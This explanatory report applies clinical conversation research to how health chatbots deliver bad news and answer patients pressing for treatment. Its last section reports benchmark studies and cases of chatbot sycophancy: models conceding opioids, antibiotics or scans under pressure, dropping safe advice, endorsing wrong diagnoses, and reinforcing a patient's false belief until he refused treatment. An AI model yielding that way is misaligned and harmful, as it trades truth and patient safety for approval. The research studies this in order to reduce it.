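SPIKES and the review of recorded conversations both start with the patient's understanding. SPIKES gives a doctor who has never delivered bad news an order to follow. The recordings add detail about the effects of particular wordings, including how timing matters. In these conversations, a positive remark usually ended talk of dying. Such a remark can be a kind way to close the discussion once the patient has finished, but if it comes too early it can prevent the discussion altogether.

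The evidence also differs. SPIKES is based mainly on expert judgement and doctors' reports that the training helped them, while the five recommendations are based on what experienced clinicians did in real conversations and how patients or relatives responded. This is better evidence about conversation, but the researchers assumed that experienced clinicians were worth copying. They included only conversations in English-speaking countries, and only two studies support the advice about uncertainty. Neither SPIKES nor the review shows that patients cope better afterwards.

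Another protocol, BREAKS, is useful for a chatbot because it limits how much to say at once. *‘BREAKS’ Protocol for Breaking Bad News* recommends warning the patient, getting their consent, and then giving the news in plain words and short sentences. It advises against long monologues and giving more than three pieces of information at a time.

### When the report arrives before the doctor calls

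A chatbot is most likely to have to give bad news when someone pastes in a scan or biopsy report that no doctor has discussed with them. In the United States, federal rules in force since 2021 allow most patients to see test results online as soon as the results are ready. The user already has the bad news, in words they may not understand, and has asked for an explanation. The chatbot usually knows much less than the doctor who ordered the test.

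Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Biased Oracle*, tested how GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 deliver a diagnosis. Each of the 156 prompts gave a patient's age, sex, education, region of origin, diagnosis (such as pancreatic cancer or Alzheimer's disease) and outlook. The model had to act as the physician and write a short speech to the patient.

Across five readability formulas, a patient would need roughly 9 to 13 years of American schooling to follow the speeches, while health organisations recommend six. On one formula, the level of Claude's speeches was 6.8 for patients with no more than a high school diploma and 12.1 for patients with a medical degree. For GPT-4o, the levels were 8.3 and 11.2. The models could adjust because the prompt stated the patient's education, which someone pasting in a report will rarely think to mention. The formulas measure features such as word and sentence length,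 so they can't show whether a patient would understand the news.

GPT-4o and Claude also scored the speeches from 1 to 3 for how much they shared the patient's feelings. Speeches about Alzheimer's disease were rated the most empathetic and those about chronic heart disease the least. These results are less reliable than the readability figures because the two models agreed poorly and GPT-4o gave higher scores than Claude did.

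The models were prompted to give a speech, so they had no chance to ask what the patient suspected, pause after a warning or respond to tears. The test therefore can't show whether they would handle a conversation well. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that these speeches are no substitute for a conversation.

### Two replies to a biopsy report

A hypothetical 61-year-old man had a colonoscopy last week. At 10 p.m. a report appears in his online record: "Sigmoid colon, biopsy: invasive adenocarcinoma, moderately differentiated." He pastes it into a chatbot and writes, "This came through tonight. What does it mean? I'm seeing the consultant on Thursday."

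One chatbot begins, "Adenocarcinoma is the most common type of colon cancer." It explains how the disease develops, describes the four stages with survival figures for each, and compares surgery with chemotherapy. It finishes, "Try to stay positive, as many effective treatments are available!"

Each statement may be accurate, but the man learns he has cancer from a definition. The report doesn't give a stage, so he can't tell which survival figure applies to him, and he may well remember the worst one. Like Tammy's paediatrician, the chatbot keeps explaining without first checking what he understands. The cheerful ending comes too soon and gives him little chance to say he is frightened.

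Another chatbot writes, "I've read the report, and I'm sorry, but the news is serious. I can explain it now, or you can hear it from your consultant. The clinic may be able to speak to you before Thursday if you ring in the morning. If you'd like me to go on, can you tell me what they've told you so far?"

He replies that the doctor saw a lump and went quiet, and that he supposes it's cancer. The chatbot answers, "Yes, I'm afraid it is. The biopsy found bowel cancer. It can't show whether the cancer has spread, so we don't yet know how treatable it is. You'll probably need scans to find out. Is there someone you can talk to tonight?"

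This reply confirms the news in the word he used and gives him only the facts he needs first. He can then stop or ask for more. If he asks about "moderately differentiated", the chatbot can explain that the term describes how the cells look under the microscope, not the stage. It can also help him with questions for Thursday if he wants.

### When the user has already asked

People who ask a direct question may find it evasive if the chatbot replies with another question. If the man had written "Is this cancer?", the chatbot should have begun with "Yes, I'm sorry, it is." His question would already have shown what he suspected, so the chatbot could go straight to the last step of the perspective-display sequence, confirming his suspicion. Maynard describes this in the clinic too, where patients often guess the news before the doctor gives it ("It is cancer, isn't it?").

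"What does it mean?" is less clear, because the man may or may not have guessed. A short warning and one easy question are reasonable here, but while the chatbot waits for his answer, he might close the chat and lie awake thinking about "serious news", a risk that a doctor in the room doesn't face. The warning therefore has to come with an offer to explain straight away and someone to contact. If he ignores the chatbot's question and writes "just tell me", it should tell him at once.

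A chatbot that refused to explain the report and sent him to his doctor would be stalling. He would still have the report and would probably search for "adenocarcinoma" online.

The warning also has to match the finding. If a scan report describes a shadow as "possibly" a tumour, a warning of "serious news" overstates the finding, and the chatbot should explain that the scan found something doctors need to check. Chatbots need to take care here because models often turn "possible" into fact when they simplify reports, as the previous section described. The chatbot can give a normal result without a warning or question first.

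### Drawing people towards the news

Asking a question when you already know the answer can look like steering. The doctor in the developmental clinic had the test results when asking the mother for her view, and if the mother had found that out afterwards, she might have felt that the doctor had led her to a conclusion. The second chatbot reduces this problem by first telling the man that it has read the report and that the news is serious. He then knows why it is asking and can skip the question.

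Copying the way hospice doctors pursued the subject is harder to justify. The doctors were responsible for their patients' care and needed to know what each would want as the illness progressed. They could also stay in the room and arrange help. A chatbot has much less reason to keep asking a stranger about his deepest worry until he mentions death, and it could not look after him if the conversation went badly. It can discuss a worry he raises and offer once to talk about the future, then leave the choice to him.

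The same approach suits indirect questions about life expectancy. If a user writes, "I don't suppose anyone can say how long I've got", the chatbot should treat this as a possible question as well as a comment on uncertainty. It can ask whether the user would like to talk about what doctors know, and whether to include figures. If it doesn't have the stage of the disease and the rest of the medical record, it should explain that it can't give a personal estimate, and what the patient's own doctor would need to give one.

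### Distress that a text system cannot see

The hospice doctors could hear sighs and silences, but a chatbot that receives only the word "ok" has no way to detect whether the user is calm or can't stop crying.

Chatbots can partly copy how doctors give bad news by phone. Doctors check that the person isn't driving and has support nearby, and they stay silent for a while after the news. A chatbot can ask whether the user has someone with them. It can't sit in silence with the user, but it can send two or three sentences and then wait. If the user seems unable to cope or mentions self-harm, the chatbot should stop explaining the report and help them reach a person straight away.

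A chatbot also can't see who is typing. The man's daughter might have pasted in the report, and he might not have read it or want to read it. Maynard notes that Japanese doctors traditionally told the family the news and withheld from the patient anything that might be discouraging. If it isn't clear whose result it is, the chatbot should ask before it writes "you have cancer".

### The target

The warning and the question in the target below come from clinical practice. The limit on how much to say comes from BREAKS, and the exception for direct questions is based on how people use chatbots.

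- Situation: a user shares a result or letter containing a serious finding that a clinician may not have discussed with them, or raises the outlook for a serious illness.
- Action: the chatbot warns that the news is serious, in words that match how certain the finding is. In the same short message, it offers to explain now, names someone the user can contact, and asks one question about what they already know or suspect. When the user wants to go on, it states the finding in plain words, using the user's own word if it is accurate. It adds the most important thing the result does not show and the next step, then waits. It gives survival figures only if the user wants them, and explains whether they apply.
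- Exceptions: if the user asks directly whether the result means cancer or another serious illness, the first sentence answers. If the finding needs urgent care, the chatbot first tells the user where to go and how soon. If the user does not want to know, it gives no details but still explains whom to contact and by when. If the result belongs to someone else, it does not assume that the patient knows.
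- Check: adult volunteers who have agreed to read upsetting material each receive a fictional report. Chance decides whether the chatbot warns and asks a question, warns and then explains in the same message, or explains without a warning. Afterwards, the volunteers state what the report found, what it left open and what they would do next. The developer also counts how many leave before they learn the finding. A fictional report can't reproduce the shock of a real one, so a clinic would then need to repeat the comparison with consenting patients and have a nurse call each of them the next day.

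## Patients who want antibiotics, and how doctors respond

Telling a patient that a cold will clear up by itself can be hard, because the patient may have come for a prescription. Viruses cause most coughs, colds and sore throats, and antibiotics don't work on viruses. Stivers (2021) reports in *Managing Patient Pressure to Prescribe Antibiotics in the Clinic* that American doctors nonetheless give antibiotics to about a third of adults and 52% of children with acute respiratory infections. Bacteria cause only about 27% of these infections in children. Each unneeded course can cause side effects and helps resistant bacteria spread.

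Tanya Stivers, John Heritage, Rita Mangione-Smith and their colleagues have studied recordings of doctor visits since the late 1990s and have found very few demands for antibiotics. Doctors nonetheless tend to blame patients for demanding them.

### How patients press for treatment without asking

Stivers and Timmermans (2021), in *Arriving at no*, analysed 68 American visits by adults with respiratory infections and found that only one patient asked for antibiotics. Direct requests for pain relief are just as rare. Stivers and Tate cite a study of 138 visits for moderate to severe pain in which one patient asked for medication.

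Patients much more often say something that makes an antibiotic look like the natural next step. The counts below come from the 68 adult visits, and one visit can appear in several rows.

| What the patient does | Example | Visits |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the problem in a way that suggests bacteria ("priming") | "Tons of green mucus" | 32 |
| Adds something to an answer that points towards treatment ("nudging") | "No it's only in my left ear and I'm flying to Chicago" | 28 |
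| Lobbies openly | Mentioning that a drug worked last time | 9 |
| Resists the diagnosis or the recommendation | "No?", on hearing that it doesn't look like strep | 15 |

Parents lobbied openly in 32 of 360 visits for children (9%). In one study of psychiatric visits, patients did so in 15 of 36.

A common form of priming is when a patient suggests a diagnosis, such as "strep throat." This puts pressure on doctors because antibiotics treat that illness. A doctor who finds a virus then has to contradict the patient as well as withhold the drug.

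Mentioning a coming holiday suggests that the patient can't wait a week to get better, though it has no bearing on whether the infection is bacterial. The Nation's Health, an American public health newspaper, describes an experiment in which doctors read about a 15-year-old girl with an ear infection. They were more willing to prescribe antibiotics when her mother stressed that she had to recover in time for a swim meet.

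Patients may not intend any of this as pressure. Someone who describes a sore throat as "like a knife" may only be trying to say how much it hurts.

### Whether the pressure works

Among adults in the recordings with no clinical signs of a bacterial infection, doctors prescribed antibiotics to 60% of those who had primed or nudged and 30% of those who had not. Doctors' beliefs about what patients or parents want also seem to matter. The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper, reports that paediatricians prescribed antibiotics for 62% of infections they considered viral when they thought the parents wanted antibiotics, and for 7% when they didn't. They also diagnosed ear infections three times as often and sinus infections seven times as often when they thought parents wanted antibiotics, so some unneeded prescriptions may look justified in the medical record.

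These associations may not be causal. People who feel worse probably describe their symptoms more vividly, and a doctor may prescribe because these patients look ill. The adult sample was also small and not random.

The pattern may not hold everywhere either. *Understanding the influence of parent-clinician communication on antibiotic prescribing for children* analysed 56 recorded visits in southern England. Parents rarely implied that they expected antibiotics, and some themselves suggested that their child had a virus. The few who seemed to want antibiotics usually left without them.

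### Actors who asked for antidepressants

The best evidence that requests change prescribing comes from a randomised trial, *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants* (Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues, 2005). Actors made 298 unannounced visits to 152 primary care doctors in California and New York State. Some played a patient with major depression, and others played one with adjustment disorder, a low mood that follows a stressful event and is usually milder. The researchers randomly assigned the actors to ask for a particular brand of antidepressant, ask about medication in general or make no request.

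| What the actor asked for | Prescribed an antidepressant for major depression | Prescribed one for adjustment disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 10% |
| Medication in general | 76% | 39% |
| A particular brand | 53% | 55% |

For major depression, asking often led to better care. The researchers defined minimally acceptable care as at least one of an antidepressant, a referral to a mental health specialist, or a follow-up visit within two weeks. Doctors offered it to 98% of actors who asked about medication in general and 56% of those who didn't ask. For adjustment disorder, where the case for a drug is weaker, naming a brand raised prescribing more than fivefold.

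Requests for medication also affected the diagnosis. Doctors recorded a mental health diagnosis for 50% of the actors portraying adjustment disorder who asked for medication and 18% of those who didn't, according to *Actor Patients' Requests for Medications Boost Prescribing for Depression*, a summary from the US National Institute of Mental Health.

deGier (2006), in *Patients' requests for antidepressants can influence physician evaluation of depression*, describes a related study in which doctors assessed depression more thoroughly, and were more likely to ask about suicide, after a general request for an antidepressant than after a request for a specific brand or no request. Naming a brand may turn the conversation into a yes-or-no decision about one product. When a user asks for a named drug, a chatbot should therefore ask about symptoms before discussing the drug.

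### Why silence counts as resistance

As the first section described, doctors carry on when a patient says nothing after a diagnosis, but try to get an answer after a treatment recommendation. A treatment plan can't go ahead without the patient's cooperation, whereas a diagnosis stands whether or not the patient agrees. Patients with no objection to a plan usually reply "okay", so silence suggests an objection.

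One of Stivers' examples shows what can lie behind the silence.

1. The doctor tells a man that he has a virus, that antibiotics won't work on it and that his body will fight it off.
2. The doctor recommends a decongestant, perhaps with a cough medicine.
3. The man says nothing during a long explanation.
4. The doctor asks whether he has questions. "No I just wanted to see if I could get something," he says, to "help me out a little".

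The silence in step 3 is passive resistance. It often comes before active resistance, in which the patient questions, challenges or rejects the plan. Patients actively resist 10% to 22% of treatment recommendations in primary care, and parents actively resist up to 40% in children's neurology.

Doctors often change the treatment plan when patients resist it. In adult visits, they changed it in nine of the 15 visits where patients resisted, three times by adding an antibiotic, and never changed it when patients didn't resist. In visits for children, doctors were 32% more likely to prescribe antibiotics inappropriately if the parents resisted.

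Typed chat has no equivalent of this silence. A user who reads a recommendation and closes the window may have accepted it, rejected it or been interrupted, and the chatbot can find out which only by asking.

### Preparing the patient during the examination

Doctors can reduce resistance to a plan without antibiotics before they recommend it. Many give an online commentary, a running description of what they find during the examination, such as "The lungs are clear" or "There's no pus". By the time the doctor recommends rest and fluids, the patient has heard several reasons to expect a mild illness. According to Stivers and Tate, parents were less likely to resist a plan without antibiotics when doctors had given this commentary.

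Stivers groups online commentary with two other ways of foreshadowing the outcome. A doctor can put off responding to a patient's suggestion ("Let me take a look") or hint at a virus in general terms ("Typically they're viruses that do this to people"). Doctors prescribed antibiotics inappropriately to 33% of adults when they foreshadowed and 59% when they didn't, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). They did not foreshadow more often with patients who had pressed early, so foreshadowing does not seem to have been a deliberate response to pressure.

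A chatbot can't examine a user's throat, but it can comment on the user's answers. For example, it can fairly say "You have no fever and you're breathing normally, which is reassuring" if the user has reported both, and the user can correct any mistake.

### What to do, then what won't work

A doctor who sees no need for antibiotics can recommend something that will help, such as honey before bed for a child's cough, or explain that antibiotics won't help, which leaves a patient who can't sleep with nothing to try. In the adult recordings, patients without signs of a bacterial infection resisted 18% of the time when the doctor began with what to do and 55% of the time when the doctor began with what wouldn't work.

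Mangione-Smith, Zhou and colleagues (2015) studied the two kinds of advice on a larger scale in *Communication Practices and Antibiotic Use for Acute Respiratory Tract Infections in Children*. They surveyed parents and 28 clinicians around Seattle after children's visits, and analysed 794 visits in which the clinician had diagnosed a viral infection.

Clinicians were about half as likely to prescribe an antibiotic when they only suggested things to do as when they neither did that nor explained that antibiotics wouldn't help (risk ratio 0.48, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.95). When they did both, they were 85% less likely to prescribe one than when they did neither (0.15, 0.06 to 0.40). Parents who heard both kinds of advice were 16% more likely to give the visit the top rating. Getting an antibiotic made no difference to ratings, so clinicians in this study had little reason to fear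 that refusing one would displease parents.

The 85% figure probably overstates what the wording achieved. A clinician who has decided to prescribe an antibiotic is unlikely to tell the parent that antibiotics don't help, so the decision may explain the wording. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics in only 42 of the 794 visits, which makes the estimates imprecise. Parents also reported from memory what the clinician had told them, and when the researchers checked these reports against video, they found that parents had noticed only 60% of the explanations that antibiotics wouldn't help. The survey did not record which advice came first, so the evidence for starting with advice on what to do comes from the smaller studies of recordings.

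Using the patient's own word for the problem may help too. Stivers and Tate found that patients with mental health problems were more likely to resist a recommendation when the doctor had described the problem differently than they had. One patient, for example, had talked about stress and then resisted when the doctor recommended an antidepressant.

### Whether training doctors reduces prescribing

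If these ways of talking reduce unneeded prescriptions, teaching them to doctors should too. Kronman, Gerber and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care for Respiratory Illness*, tested this with a programme called DART. Clinicians took online lessons on communication and on when to prescribe, and received reports comparing their own prescribing with that of the lowest prescribers. Nineteen American paediatric practices started the programme at different times, in random order, and the researchers compared prescribing before and after across 72,723 visits.

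In the months after the programme, the probability of an antibiotic prescription was 7% lower than before for respiratory infections overall and 40% lower for viral ones. But 16 of the 57 clinicians skipped some or all of the lessons and still received the reports. Their prescribing for viral infections fell by 47%, compared with 38% among those who completed every lesson. The trial can't show whether the reports caused most of the reduction or clinicians picked up the wording from colleagues, which was possible because at least six practices had clinicians in both groups.

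*Let's Talk About Antibiotics* (Goggin, Hurley and colleagues, 2022) came closer to isolating the effect of communication. All 41 clinicians in the trial had a 20-minute session on diagnosis and treatment, and all parents watched a 90-second video about antibiotics. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, had another 50 minutes of training in communication. Inappropriate prescribing was 7.8% in that group and 9.4% in the other, and after adjustment the odds were practically equal (odds ratio 0.99, 0.52 to 1.89). The interval is wide enough to include both a useful benefit and harm. Better wording also had little left to improve, because inappropriate prescribing was low in both groups and parents had just learned when antibiotics work.

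An earlier European trial had a better result, with online communication training by itself reducing antibiotic prescribing for adults by 9% across 246 practices, according to Kronman and colleagues. Teaching doctors to talk differently may therefore help, but the evidence is mixed. Changing a chatbot's wording costs less than retraining doctors, so having the chatbot start with what to do is worth trying even if the benefit is small.

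### Five ways to recommend a treatment

Doctors also choose how much say to give the patient when they make a recommendation. Stivers and Tate describe five forms of recommendation, based on primary care visits in the United States and Britain. The last column is an interpretation of the examples.

| Form | Example | What it leaves to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouncement | "I am starting you on X" | Going along or objecting |
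| Suggestion | "You could try X" | Whether to try it |
| Proposal | "Let's try X and see how it goes" | A share in a joint decision |
| Offer | "If you'd like I can give you X" | Whether they want it at all |
| Assertion | "X can work well" | Working out that this is a recommendation |

Pronouncements are the most common form in primary care. The other four invite the patient to take part, and patients resist them more often. Opel, Heritage and colleagues found something similar for childhood vaccines in a 2013 study. Parents were more likely to agree when the paediatrician opened with a statement such as "He needs three shots today" than with a question such as "Are you comfortable with doing three shots today?"

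As in the first section, the study can't show whether softer wording causes resistance or whether doctors soften their wording when they expect resistance. For example, a paediatrician who remembers that a mother was worried about vaccines last time may expect her to object, and so ask gently.

Research on cancer care shows that doctors adapt the form of their recommendations to the situation. Oncologists mostly invited patients to take part in decisions about a first treatment or a side problem such as nausea, and used pronouncements for follow-up care. This fits the idea that doctors choose softer forms when they expect the patient to have a view, but it doesn't rule out that the wording also has an effect.

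To settle the question, a trial would have to assign the wording at random, as Heritage and colleagues did with "something else". It would also have to check whether patients take their medicine at home, because a patient who says "okay" to a pronouncement may never take the pills. When a parent objects in the clinic, the doctor at least knows about it.

### Whether steering respects the patient

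When there is a clear standard of care, Stivers and Tate treat the patient's acceptance as the goal, because a patient who pushes for something else may get worse treatment. The choice also affects other people, since antibiotic resistance spreads. The California Department of Public Health's *Are patients pressuring you?* teaches prescribers to foreshadow throughout the visit so that there is "less pushback".

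MDedge, a medical news site, reports objections that foreshadowing could manipulate patients before the doctor has a firm diagnosis and could lead the doctor to miss a serious bacterial infection. Stivers acknowledged that the approach was a gamble, and recommended a neutral remark early in the visit, such as "we are seeing a lot of viral infections at the present".

The disagreement is partly about what counts as pressure. *Study finds patient pressure can sway antibiotic prescribing*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, quotes a doctor named Hallberg as saying, "The pressure I get is people want to feel better". Hallberg thinks doctors sometimes mistake that wish for a demand. A doctor who treats every extra detail as pressure to prescribe may dismiss an important symptom.

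Doctors can't avoid influencing patients, because they have to mention something first. Mentioning honey before antibiotics is as honest as the reverse order. A more useful test is whether the wording makes it easier or harder for patients to mention a fact that would change the plan.

Online commentary does well on this test. When one doctor reported seeing no pus, the patient answered that there had been some the day before. Stivers counts that reply as resistance, but it also gave the doctor information about the illness, which the patient could offer because the doctor had stated the finding aloud. Predicting a virus before the examination does worse because it gives the patient no finding to correct and may make the doctor slower to reconsider the diagnosis.

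Persuasion is hardest to defend when the benefit is uncertain. Stivers and Tate describe oncologists who told patients resisting treatment that they might die of the cancer. Some of these patients had advanced cancer that the treatment might not have cured. Whether more treatment was worth it depended on how they wanted to spend the time they had left.

### Decisions led by evidence and decisions led by values

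How firmly a doctor should recommend something depends on whether the decision is evidence-led or value-led. An evidence-led decision has a clear standard of care. For example, an antibiotic won't shorten a cold, whatever the patient prefers. In a value-led decision, several treatments have similar risks and success rates, so the patient's preferences should decide between them.

Many visits involve both decisions that should follow the evidence and decisions that can follow the patient's preference. Whether to take antibiotics for a cold should depend on the evidence, but the patient can choose between honey, lozenges and a painkiller. Major depression needs some response, but Kravitz and colleagues counted a drug, a referral or a prompt follow-up visit as acceptable care. A doctor can therefore insist that the depression needs attention and still let the patient choose how to begin.

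A patient's resistance can reveal that a decision is less clear-cut than the doctor assumed. In the adult recordings, one patient resisted an antibiotic because earlier courses had given her yeast infections. When parents resisted a change of medication, neurologists sometimes postponed it until the next visit or offered an alternative. Doctors need to find out why someone objects before they try to overcome the objection.

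When a decision depends on the patient's values, doctors often list the possible treatments and ask the patient to choose, which is called option-listing. This can give patients less choice than it seems to, because doctors may signal which option they prefer or argue against the others. Oncologists usually showed a preference when standard treatments were available, and listed options neutrally when earlier treatments had failed. A patient could therefore take a neutral list as a sign of a poor prognosis.

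Chatbots can easily produce long lists of options, but an unranked list suits few decisions. A patient with a cold needs a recommendation, while a patient choosing between two equally effective treatments for heavy periods needs to know what living with each would be like and to have a chance to explain what matters to them.

### Leftover amoxicillin

A hypothetical 28-year-old woman writes to a chatbot on a Wednesday. She has had a sore throat, a cough and a runny nose for four days, and she thinks it's strep. She has six capsules of amoxicillin left from last year and is flying to a wedding on Saturday. She asks whether she should start taking them.

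Her message contains a candidate diagnosis, a deadline and a drug she can take without anyone's permission. A doctor could decline to prescribe, but the chatbot has only its wording to work with. It first asks about fever, trouble breathing or swallowing, other illnesses and any medicines she takes. She reports none of these, and the chatbot replies:

"It's reassuring that you have no fever and can breathe and swallow normally. A cough and runny nose also make a virus more likely than strep. I suggest taking paracetamol for the throat and asking a pharmacist whether a decongestant would suit you for the flight. It's best not to take the amoxicillin, because it doesn't work on viruses, and six capsules wouldn't be a proper course for strep anyway. If you get a fever or the throat gets worse, you should see a GP, who can test for strep. If you can't swallow fluids or have trouble breathing,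 you need emergency help. Is there something that would make this plan difficult before Saturday?"

The reply comments on her answers, then explains what to do before saying what won't work. It offers help with the flight because of the wedding, but doesn't treat the wedding as a reason for antibiotics. It takes her suggestion of strep seriously by naming the test that could confirm it. The closing question replaces the "okay" that a doctor would listen for. The question uses the word "something" because she may have an obstacle she hasn't mentioned.

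### The target

The order of the advice below comes from the recordings, and the split between evidence and values comes from Stivers and Tate. Nobody has tested the closing question.

- Situation: the chatbot recommends a treatment, a test or waiting, including when the user has suggested something else.
- Action: it first comments on any reassuring answers the user has given. If there is a clear standard of care, it makes one plain recommendation, beginning with what the user can do. It then explains what won't help and why, and what would change the advice. It ends by asking whether something would make the plan difficult. If the decision turns on the user's values, it asks what matters most to them and compares the options on those points. It gives a preference only if the user wants one, along with the reason.
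- Exceptions: in an emergency, the chatbot tells the user where to go and does not present this as a choice. It never comments on a finding that would need an examination. If the user reports a new symptom, an allergy or a bad experience with a treatment, it reconsiders the recommendation. Repeating a request is not new information.
- Check: members of the public act out written cases for which doctors have agreed on the standard of care or agreed that there is none. Chance decides whether the chatbot recommends, proposes or offers the treatment. In some of the cases, the recommendation is wrong because of a fact that only the participant's card contains, such as an allergy. The developer counts how many people accept good advice and how many speak up about bad advice, and rejects any wording that raises the first number by lowering the second.

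## Chatbots under pressure from patients

Chatbots, like the doctors in the previous section, sometimes change their advice when a patient pressures them. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of truth or safety. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) retells the case of an elderly man with chronic leukaemia. A chatbot reinforced his false belief that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make it worse. Two doctors whose study the chatbot had cited told the family that the chatbot was wrong, but he still refused treatment and relented only when it was too late.

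### Simulated patients who never accept a refusal

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 19 models responded to this kind of pressure when playing an emergency doctor. Each model had the relevant guideline and instructions to be empathetic. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, played patients who wanted care that guidelines advise against. Its instructions were to keep asking for ten exchanges, whatever the doctor replied.

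The patients used five tactics: they expressed fear ("What if it's a brain tumor?"), mentioned friends or earlier doctors, repeated their demands, treated the matter as already settled, or cited supposed studies. Each model had 75 conversations, for a total of 1,425. The table shows how often the models agreed to the request, with three models as examples.

| Patient | Request | All 19 models | GPT-5 | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
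|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two days of migraine-like headache, no warning signs | CT scan | 44.0% | 52% | 52% | 68% |
| Eight days of viral sinusitis | Antibiotics | 37.9% | 0% | 32% | 60% |
| Three days of back pain after lifting | Opioids | 27.2% | 0% | 56% | 12% |

The choice of model mattered most. Mistral Medium 3.1 gave in during every conversation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 Mini never did. Seven models gave in less than 10% of the time, and six did so more than half the time. Newer models were not consistently better at resisting. The tactics had similar success rates, from 35.1% to 39.3%, although the study was too small to detect differences of less than about 15 percentage points.

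A panel of three models classified each conversation by majority vote, and two doctors independently rated 95 of the conversations. The doctors and the panel agreed almost perfectly on whether the chatbot had given in to the patient (Cohen's kappa 0.96 and 0.94, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The panel was worse at detecting evasion. One doctor thought the chatbot had avoided the request in five conversations and the other in ten, but the panel classified none as evasive. Some refusals that the panel classified as appropriate may therefore have left the patient without a clear answer.

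Few real patients behave like this. They rarely ask for a treatment outright, as the previous section described, so the test is better evidence of which models withstand sustained pressure than of how often chatbots give bad advice.

### Why scans might be easier to get than opioids

Peng and colleagues suggest that models give less weight to delayed harms. Opioids can cause addiction or a fatal overdose, and the text that models learn from describes these dangers often and vividly. The harms of an unnecessary CT scan are less certain and come later. The scan exposes the patient to radiation and may reveal something harmless that leads to more tests.

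The explanation is plausible, but the results only partly fit it. Antibiotic resistance is also a delayed harm that falls mostly on other people, yet GPT-5 refused antibiotics every time and agreed to scans about half the time. GPT-5 Mini agreed to opioids more often than to scans or antibiotics. The requests also differ in other ways. Developers may have trained models to be especially careful with opioids, and ordering a scan can seem cautious when the aim is not to miss a tumour.

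A better test would keep the request the same and change only the harm. For example, the guideline could warn one group of models about an immediate reaction to the dye used in some scans, and another group about a later risk of cancer.

### Newer models and simple disagreement

Two later tests included models released in 2026. In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) wrote 600 dialogues in which a user holds an unsafe belief about a medicine, self-care or a worrying symptom, and ran them on 20 models. The user sends five messages in each dialogue, which become more forceful in a fixed order.

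| Message | What the user does | Replies that agreed with the unsafe belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about the belief | 5.9% |
| 2 | Argues from personal experience | 58.5% |
| 3 | Mentions friends or family who agree | 39.0% |
| 4 | Cites articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| 5 | Demands agreement | 75.7% |

At the third message, 46.3% of replies were noncommittal, so the drop there was not a recovery. The messages always came in the same order, so the test can't show whether personal experience is especially persuasive or whether any second message would have had the same effect. The user's messages were also written in advance, so even an excellent explanation could not change the user's mind.

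GPT-5.4-Mini did best, but half of its conversations still contained at least one unsafe reply. Models did worst when users played down symptoms that needed medical attention. Telling models not to be sycophantic lowered unsafe agreement from 58.0% to 43.9% of replies. In one dialogue with such an instruction, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B spent three turns giving safe advice about taking two products that both contain paracetamol, then abandoned that advice when the user cited outside evidence.

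Manoranjan and colleagues tested the effect of patient pressure separately from that of new medical information. They turned 1,391 exam questions and case reports into first-person accounts and had nine models rank the five most likely diagnoses for each. A simulated patient then argued for a wrong diagnosis over three turns without adding any symptoms.

On average, the models moved the patient's wrong diagnosis to the top in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that diagnosis was a close alternative to the right one. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which powered the free versions of two popular chat assistants, did so for 10.7% and 15.7% of the close alternatives. Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted a disease the researchers had made up, while Google's older open model Gemma 3 27B accepted made-up diseases half the time.

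The models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations when the patient expressed only mild doubt and didn't suggest another diagnosis. Changing a diagnosis can be right if the first one was wrong, but every model became less accurate on the exam questions when the patient pushed for a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy when that answer was a close alternative.

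These models had enough knowledge to give better final answers than they did. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) also reports a gap between the knowledge models have and the answers they maintain under pressure. A chatbot's first answer to an exam question is therefore a poor guide to what it will have told a worried patient by the end of a conversation.

### Leading questions in real chats

Real users often invite agreement less directly. For *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected about 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots, containing 25,000 user messages. They looked for leading questions about treatment, such as "Will this drug work for my condition?" rather than "What would be the best drug for my condition?" The first question names a treatment and favours a yes, much as a patient's candidate diagnosis suggests an answer to the doctor.

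About 23% of messages asking for treatment recommendations contained a leading question. Many of these questions were harmless because the user named a suitable treatment. Two clinicians each reviewed 75 of the leading questions. One thought 26 asked about an inappropriate treatment and the other thought 28 did, but they agreed on only 18. Even clinicians may differ on which suggestions a chatbot should oppose.

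Some users asked what dose to take of a herb or supplement that was not an accepted treatment for their condition. Asking about the dose presupposes that they should take it, and a chatbot that simply gives one accepts that assumption. In another conversation, a parent wanted to carry out a procedure on a child at home. The chatbot warned that only a professional should do it, then gave instructions anyway.

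Paruchuri and colleagues analysed what users wrote, not whether chatbots agreed, so the 23% is not a rate of sycophancy. A model labelled the messages, and a reviewer who checked a sample of its leading-question labels found 88% correct. The study does show that tests with many rounds of argument miss much of ordinary use, because more than half of the conversations contained only one user message and open disagreement was rare. A chatbot therefore needs to handle the assumption in the user's first question.

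### How training on approval can teach agreement

As the first section described, developers train chatbots to give replies that people rate highly. Often a second model learns to predict those ratings and scores the chatbot's replies. If people tend to prefer a reply that confirms their view, even when that view is wrong, the scoring model learns to reward agreement and the chatbot learns to agree.

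Chatbots can become sycophantic without developers intending it. Peng and colleagues describe an April 2025 update after which GPT-4o endorsed users' implausible claims. Manoranjan and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warmer made them more likely to validate false beliefs. They also cite a study in which warning people about sycophancy changed how they saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them, so developers can't leave the problem to users.

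Doctors can face a similar incentive, because many American health systems link their pay to patients' satisfaction scores. Stivers and Tate cite a 2018 study of opioid prescribing in which doctors with such incentives reported an effect on their prescribing three times as often as doctors without them. The study relied on doctors' own reports rather than prescription counts, and doctors with these incentives may differ from the others in other ways.

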